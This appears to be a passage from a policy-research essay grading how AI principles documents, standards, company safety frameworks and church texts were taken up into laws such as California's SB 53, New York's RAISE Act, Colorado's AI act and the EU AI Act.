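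Comparing what happened to one document in several places is more useful. Examples include the privacy code in Canada's Parliament and in the provinces, the ecocide definition in Belgium and France, and the Declaration of Helsinki in countries that do and don't require compliance. Because the document is the same in each comparison, its wording can't explain differences in the results. A hazard model can use this evidence by giving each document its own constant, which leaves only differences between jurisdictions and years to explain uptake.

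Comparing the two Salvadoran mining texts comes close to the same test over time. The 2017 bill grew out of the Mesa's drafts, so the sponsor and the legal situation had changed far more than the proposal.

Estimating how a document's text affects its uptake requires comparing documents that were available to the same lawmakers at the same time. The pairs in the table are of limited use for this because governments enacted neither the Earth Charter nor IUCN's more precise draft treaty, and Global Privacy Control differed from Do Not Track in its legal backing as well as its wording.

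A study could make many more of these comparisons by starting from laws. For each law, the researcher would list every document on the subject that the drafters could have used and ask what set the chosen one apart. For California's emissions act, the candidates would include every published method of counting a company's greenhouse gases. The legislators, lobbyists and deadlines were the same for all of them, so the political setting could not explain why the Greenhouse Gas Protocol was chosen. The design can't show why California legislated at all, and it leaves out documents on subjects where no law passed, but it would still be the fairest test of whether a document's drafting affects its uptake.

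## What this suggests for AI principles documents

California's law regulating the most advanced AI models, passed in September 2025, already allows a small version of this comparison. Legislators could draw on hundreds of principles documents, a new international standard, and the safety policies AI companies had written for themselves. They built the law around the companies' policies and made almost no visible use of the principles.

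### The Asilomar AI Principles in California

The Future of Life Institute, an NGO that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised the January 2017 meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles. It was held at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind" and says their supporters include leading researchers at Google DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI.

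Both houses of California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in a 2018 resolution, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The resolution prints all 23 principles, so a text-matching program would give it a near-perfect score and a hasty coder might give it a 5. But the Legislature only "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values, and the resolution contains no duties. It gets a 1, like any other official record that names a document without giving it legal force.

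The political response is consistent with that grade. In 2023 a legislator introduced almost the same resolution again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) lists no registered supporters or opponents for it, and notes that nobody voted against the 2018 version. The Assembly passed the new resolution by 74 votes to 0, and the last action recorded in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is its referral to a Senate committee. Technology companies would very likely have registered a position if they had expected the principles to bind them.

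The principles' ideas are hard to find in California's later AI law. Principle 21 calls for efforts to reduce AI risks "commensurate with their expected impact", and the findings of the 2025 act call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The idea is the same, but matching precautions to the size of a risk is far older than either text, so this overlap doesn't score a 2. Principle 22, on strict control of AI systems that improve themselves, is more distinctive, but no duty in the act applies specifically to such systems.

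### ISO/IEC 42001 in Colorado

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. Two private standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published it jointly in December 2023. Like other management standards, it prescribes policies, responsibilities and reviews, but not how well a system must perform.

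Colorado took up ISO/IEC 42001 within five months of its publication. The state's AI act of May 2024 required companies using high-risk AI systems to run a risk management programme. It named the standard and a framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, as benchmarks, and accepted equivalents. The standard therefore gets a conditional 4. In the earlier comparison, the neurologists' guideline took seven years to reach the same grade.

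The act never took effect. In October 2025 the governor set up a working group to replace it, and the legislature adopted the group's proposal "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, LawFuel reports, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. It dropped the risk management programmes and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Colorado Legislature Approves Comprehensive Rewrite of State AI Law*, the legal defences for companies that followed a recognised framework.

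The standard's entry for Colorado should therefore record a conditional 4 and note that the reference to the standard was enacted but repealed before it took effect. The standard itself does not seem to have caused the repeal. Legislators removed the duty that the standard was supposed to help companies meet, and the reference was removed with it. By contrast, a text from a group appointed by the governor became law two months after it was published.

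### Company safety frameworks in California and New York

A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe and for responding if it could. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies each promised the British and South Korean governments to publish one.

California's SB 53 made that practice mandatory. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers that have yearly revenues above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

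The frameworks get a 2 for the concept, and the evidence of causation is unusually good. The legislature stated in the act's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice. Legislators write findings to justify a law, so they are not neutral evidence, but this one fits the dates, and politicians had little reason to credit the companies falsely. The finding names no company, so the 2 applies to the frameworks as a group. Governments also deserve some of the credit, since several companies wrote their frameworks only after the 2024 promise.

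The duty to comply is harder to grade. Readers have to open a company's framework to find out what the law requires of that company, which is the test for a 4. The closest parallel is the EU directive that can hold traders to voluntary codes they have signed. Each framework should likewise get a 4, though it binds only the company that wrote it. The reference is dynamic, because a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

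Frameworks that companies wrote after the act took effect in January 2026 should be counted separately. The act already provided for them, so their legal force does not show whether they persuaded anyone.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is mostly a copy of California's law rather than a separate success for the frameworks. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendments became law on 27 March 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, repeats California's 44-word sentence about voluntary frameworks with one word changed. The two sentences score 85 out of 88 on the scoring that gives 2 points for a matching word and takes 1 away for a mismatch. The ten topics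 are also nearly identical.

The two acts should therefore not count as independent adoptions, although New York kept some stricter terms. A developer there must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days unless somebody is in imminent danger. New York also requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it.

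### State-sponsored texts in the EU

The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* make a useful comparison because the European Commission appointed the expert group that wrote them. The group set out seven requirements in 2019, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cites the guidelines and calls the seven principles "non-binding", which on its own would score a 1.

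The articles support a score of 2. The act's rules for high-risk systems cover human oversight, robustness, transparency and data governance, and the Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal that the proposed requirements derived from the group's guidelines. Such a memorandum is weak evidence by itself, but the same Commission departments had organised the group, piloted its guidelines and drafted the bill, so the guidelines very likely played some part.

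That closeness also limits the comparison. The Commission was partly taking up its own work, so the fact that no private AI principles document has a clear 2 in a major AI law does not show that state backing made the difference.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is another state-sponsored text. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must write a framework with risk thresholds and safeguards, much as in California. Under the AI Act, a company may show that it meets its legal duties by using the code or in another way, so the code gets a conditional 4. The older company frameworks get a conditional 2 through the code, though here too the idea may have come from the governments' 2024 agreement instead.

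In *Tracing the Moving Target*, presented in 2026, Deoda and Natani look more broadly at how AI values move through the EU's institutions. They collected more than 500 official documents dated from January 2018 to April 2025 that contain any of 15 phrases, such as "ethical AI" and "green AI". They sorted them into preparatory texts, such as white papers and opinions, and "actionable" ones. "Trustworthy AI" was the most common phrase, appearing in 149 documents and peaking in 2021. "Human-centric AI" appeared in 65 and "ethical AI" in 53.

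Deoda and Natani classed only about 15% to 20% of the 149 documents containing "trustworthy AI" as actionable, or roughly 22 to 30 documents. They see a gap between rhetoric and regulation. The share that is binding law is probably even lower, because their actionable class includes legislative resolutions and proposals for directives, neither of which is binding.

The percentage also depends on how much the institutions write. If an advisory committee published another 50 opinions on trustworthy AI, the percentage would fall even though no law had changed. For rare phrases, the percentage can be high on little evidence. "Fair AI" reached 100% in the years when it appeared, but in only a handful of documents. And because the method counts whole documents, a law that mentions a phrase in one recital counts as much as a law that devotes a chapter of duties to it. Deoda and Natani acknowledge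 that a keyword search cannot tell support from criticism, and that a phrase may disappear because a broader one has absorbed it. Their method is good for finding the years when an idea reached legislators, but someone would still have to read the laws' articles to grade its uptake.

### Church documents on AI

No church document on AI appears to have left a trace in binding law. The three most prominent all get a 0.

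The oldest is the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), whose first signatories were the academy's president, Microsoft, IBM, the head of the UN's food agency and Italy's innovation minister. But AI and Faith says it is not an official document of the academy and credits it to a group of AI experts. The Rome Call sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

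Three of its passages resemble later law, and each has an older source:

| Passage in the Rome Call | Similar rule in the EU AI Act | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| People must know when they are dealing with a machine | Providers must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | The EU expert group's guidelines of 2019 |
| Individuals should get "information on the logic behind the algorithms" | A right to an explanation of some decisions | The GDPR of 2016, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
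| New rules for technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition | Stricter rules for high-risk systems and limits on facial recognition | A Commission white paper published nine days before the Call |

In the second row, the Call may even have borrowed from the law. Italy's 2025 AI law does not clearly show uptake either, although an Italian minister signed the Call. The law promotes an "anthropocentric" approach, but that may have come from the AI Act, which was already promoting "human-centric" AI.

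*Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, came too late to influence the AI Act. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI fails the same hoop test for most laws. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). By then California and New York had finished their acts, and Colorado's governor had signed that state's new law the day before.

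Politicians have welcomed the encyclical, which may make its future influence harder to measure. A Commission spokesman said it reflected principles already embedded in the EU's approach, according to a report first published by the National Catholic Register. If he is right, later European laws could resemble the encyclical simply because both resemble existing law. At about the time of his statement, the European Parliament voted to postpone some of the AI Act's obligations.

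### Grades so far

| Document | Law or resolution | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | California's resolution of 2018 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Colorado's act of 2024 | 4, conditional, never in force |
| Company safety frameworks | California's SB 53 | 2 for the concept, and 4 binding only the author |
| Company safety frameworks | New York's RAISE Act | The same from January 2027, copied from California |
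| EU expert group's guidelines (state-sponsored) | EU AI Act | 2 |
| Rome Call, *Antiqua et nova*, *Magnifica humanitas* | None | 0 |

### Two documents on the feature table

The earlier comparison of 17 documents suggested that law-ready text mattered most when it was available while lawmakers were at work. The next table rates the Rome Call and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on the same seven features, using the version of the policy that applied when California passed SB 53. The policy, first published in 2023, links stricter security and safeguards to tests of what a model can do. Its safety levels loosely follow the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

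| Feature | Rome Call | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Precise duties | No | Partly |
| Law-ready text | No | Partly |
| Officials among drafters | ? | No |
| Industry consent | Partly | Partly |
| Maintained | ? | Yes |
| Ready at an opening | Yes | Yes |
| Existing hook | No | No |
| Highest grade | 0 | 2, or 4 binding only its author |

The Rome Call's first principle says in one list that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable, and in the other that they must be "understandable to all", which is a far higher bar. Neither version specifies who has to do the explaining. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, found this to be a wider problem in 47 AI documents, most of them non-binding. Drafters often turn actions into abstract nouns, writing "transparency" instead of saying that a company must publish its test results. That makes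 agreement easier, but Qiu and Cheng argue that the resulting ambiguity makes the norms harder to enforce.

Coders could make this feature less subjective by recording who does what in each sentence. In *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, Lee has designed a study of AI companies' documents that would identify the grammatical agent of each commitment and note passive constructions and hedges that obscure who is responsible. The study has no results yet, but the same coding would work for church and NGO documents.

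Anthropic's policy scores higher on precision because it names the dangerous abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. Its rating is only "partly" because the company itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold. The policy also addresses one company's staff and committees, so a legislature could not copy its text into a statute that applies to everyone.

Industry consent is the hardest feature to score for the Rome Call. Microsoft and IBM signed it, but signing required little of them. Evers's *Talking Past Each Other* compares how the Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and 2023. Their language was largely similar while the norms were voluntary and diverged once binding legislation was in prospect. The study covers only two companies and cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act proposal, so this pattern is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it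 holds generally, a company's signature on a vague document is a poor guide to whether it would accept a law.

The question marks show where facts are missing. An Italian minister signed the Call, and a foundation promotes it and collects signatures, but this doesn't show that the minister helped draft the text or that the foundation revises it.

The Rome Call and the company policy were both ready when an opportunity to regulate arose, but neither had text that was fully ready to be used in law. In the earlier comparison, six documents had only one of those two features in full, and none of them scored above 2. The Rome Call fits that pattern. The company policy also fits if it scores 2 for its concept, but not if it scores 4.

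Changing one rating would change the result. A coder could reasonably mark the policy's text as law-ready, since California made it enforceable without changing the wording. The policy would then join the seven documents with both features, of which six reached grade 3 or higher. But this coder would be relying on knowledge of what California did, which should not affect the rating.

The patterns are also weak. If the 13 documents had been a random sample, six successes in seven would be compatible with a true rate from 42% to almost 100%, and none in six with a true rate from 0% to 46%. The two ranges overlap, and the sample was not random. The scores give modest reason to expect that documents like the Rome Call will rarely be named in an AI statute, but they are not enough to estimate a useful probability.

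### The worry that firms write their own rules

SB 53 specifies what a framework must discuss but not how safe a model must be. A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can revise both. A vague framework is hard to breach, so the duty to comply may reward companies that promise less. The penalties are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that must write a framework.

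New York's amendments seem to bear out this worry. Morrison Foerster reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, the final text required less of developers than the version the legislature had passed.

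The standard reply is that a law based on tested practice is more likely to work. Companies already had staff and procedures for producing frameworks, so California could make the duty enforceable within months. New York's governor gave a similar reason for changing the RAISE Act. She objected in her memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Canada's earlier privacy act was also built on terms that businesses had already accepted.

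SB 53 also had backing from outside the industry. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, names three advocacy groups as its source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The companies' own documents were useful to campaigners because it was awkward for a company to call a duty impossible after publishing a plan to meet it. The act also goes beyond voluntary practice by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requiring companies to report serious incidents.

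The reply is convincing about procedures but much less so about safety. Companies have shown that they can write frameworks, test models against them and publish the results. Nobody has shown that a framework would prevent the catastrophes it describes, because no framework has been tested in such a situation. A company's judgement that a model is safe enough is also harder to audit than the emissions figures reported under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

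A researcher could test whether legal force weakens the frameworks by comparing each company's last version before January 2026 with later ones and marking every commitment as weaker, equal or stronger. Frameworks from companies below California's revenue threshold would serve as a rough control group, though there may be very few of them. If commitments became vaguer at the large companies but not at the others, that would be good evidence that legal force weakens the frameworks.

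### Where the analogy is weakest

The earlier cases mostly concerned subjects that changed slowly. Doctors diagnose brain death today in much the same way as in 2010, whereas a rule written for AI models in 2023 may miss the dangers of models in 2026. California has planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the act's definitions, including the computing threshold. Fast change favours documents that a permanent body maintains, but it may also favour laws that cite no such documents and leave the details to a regulator.

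AI documents also overlap more than those in the other fields. Qiu and Cheng found safety, fairness and a human-centred approach across their 47 documents, and far longer lists of AI documents exist. When hundreds of organisations have called for transparency, no single document can earn a 2 just because a law requires it. The low grades for the Rome Call and the Asilomar principles may partly reflect this overlap. Together, the documents may have made transparency seem an obvious requirement, but the uptake scale can't attribute that influence to any one of them.

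There are very few completed laws to learn from, and the three American state acts provide close to a single independent observation. One was repealed before it applied, another takes effect in January 2027 and copies most of its text from the third, and the third is less than a year old.

The follow-up period has also been short. The Rome Call was six years and nine months old in early December 2026. At that age, four of the nine earlier documents with a known date of uptake had not yet reached their highest grade: the neurologists' guideline, *Donum vitae*, the Helsinki Rules on rivers and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The Call's 0 might therefore be temporary. But all nine documents eventually succeeded, and most declarations don't, so the comparison shows only that it is too early to record a final failure. The encyclical is only about six months old, so a 0 means almost nothing.

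### Congress as a live test

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI in late 2026, although several bills were pending in Congress. The encyclical has drawn interest there, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. Researchers can therefore record predictions about its uptake before the outcome is known, which was impossible for the historical cases.

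The earlier evidence suggests that a federal act would be more likely to require safety frameworks or cite a technical standard than to borrow from the Asilomar principles or the Rome Call. If members of Congress quote the encyclical in debate, the encyclical would score a 1. It seems much less likely to appear in a binding provision.

Predicting a 0 for every document would be right most of the time, so the test should reward forecasters for identifying the few that succeed. Coders should rate the documents' features now, before the outcomes are known. They should also save each version of the bills, because a clause added after a hearing probably has a different source from one in the first draft.

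California's SB 53 complicates the test. If Congress requires frameworks on the same ten topics, it will probably have taken them from SB 53 rather than from any company's document. Phrases that California's drafters wrote, such as "clearly and conspicuously publish", would help to identify SB 53 as the source if they appeared in the federal act. A federal act could also override the state laws. The frameworks' grades in California and New York would then get end dates, and the frameworks would gain a new entry for the whole country at the same time.
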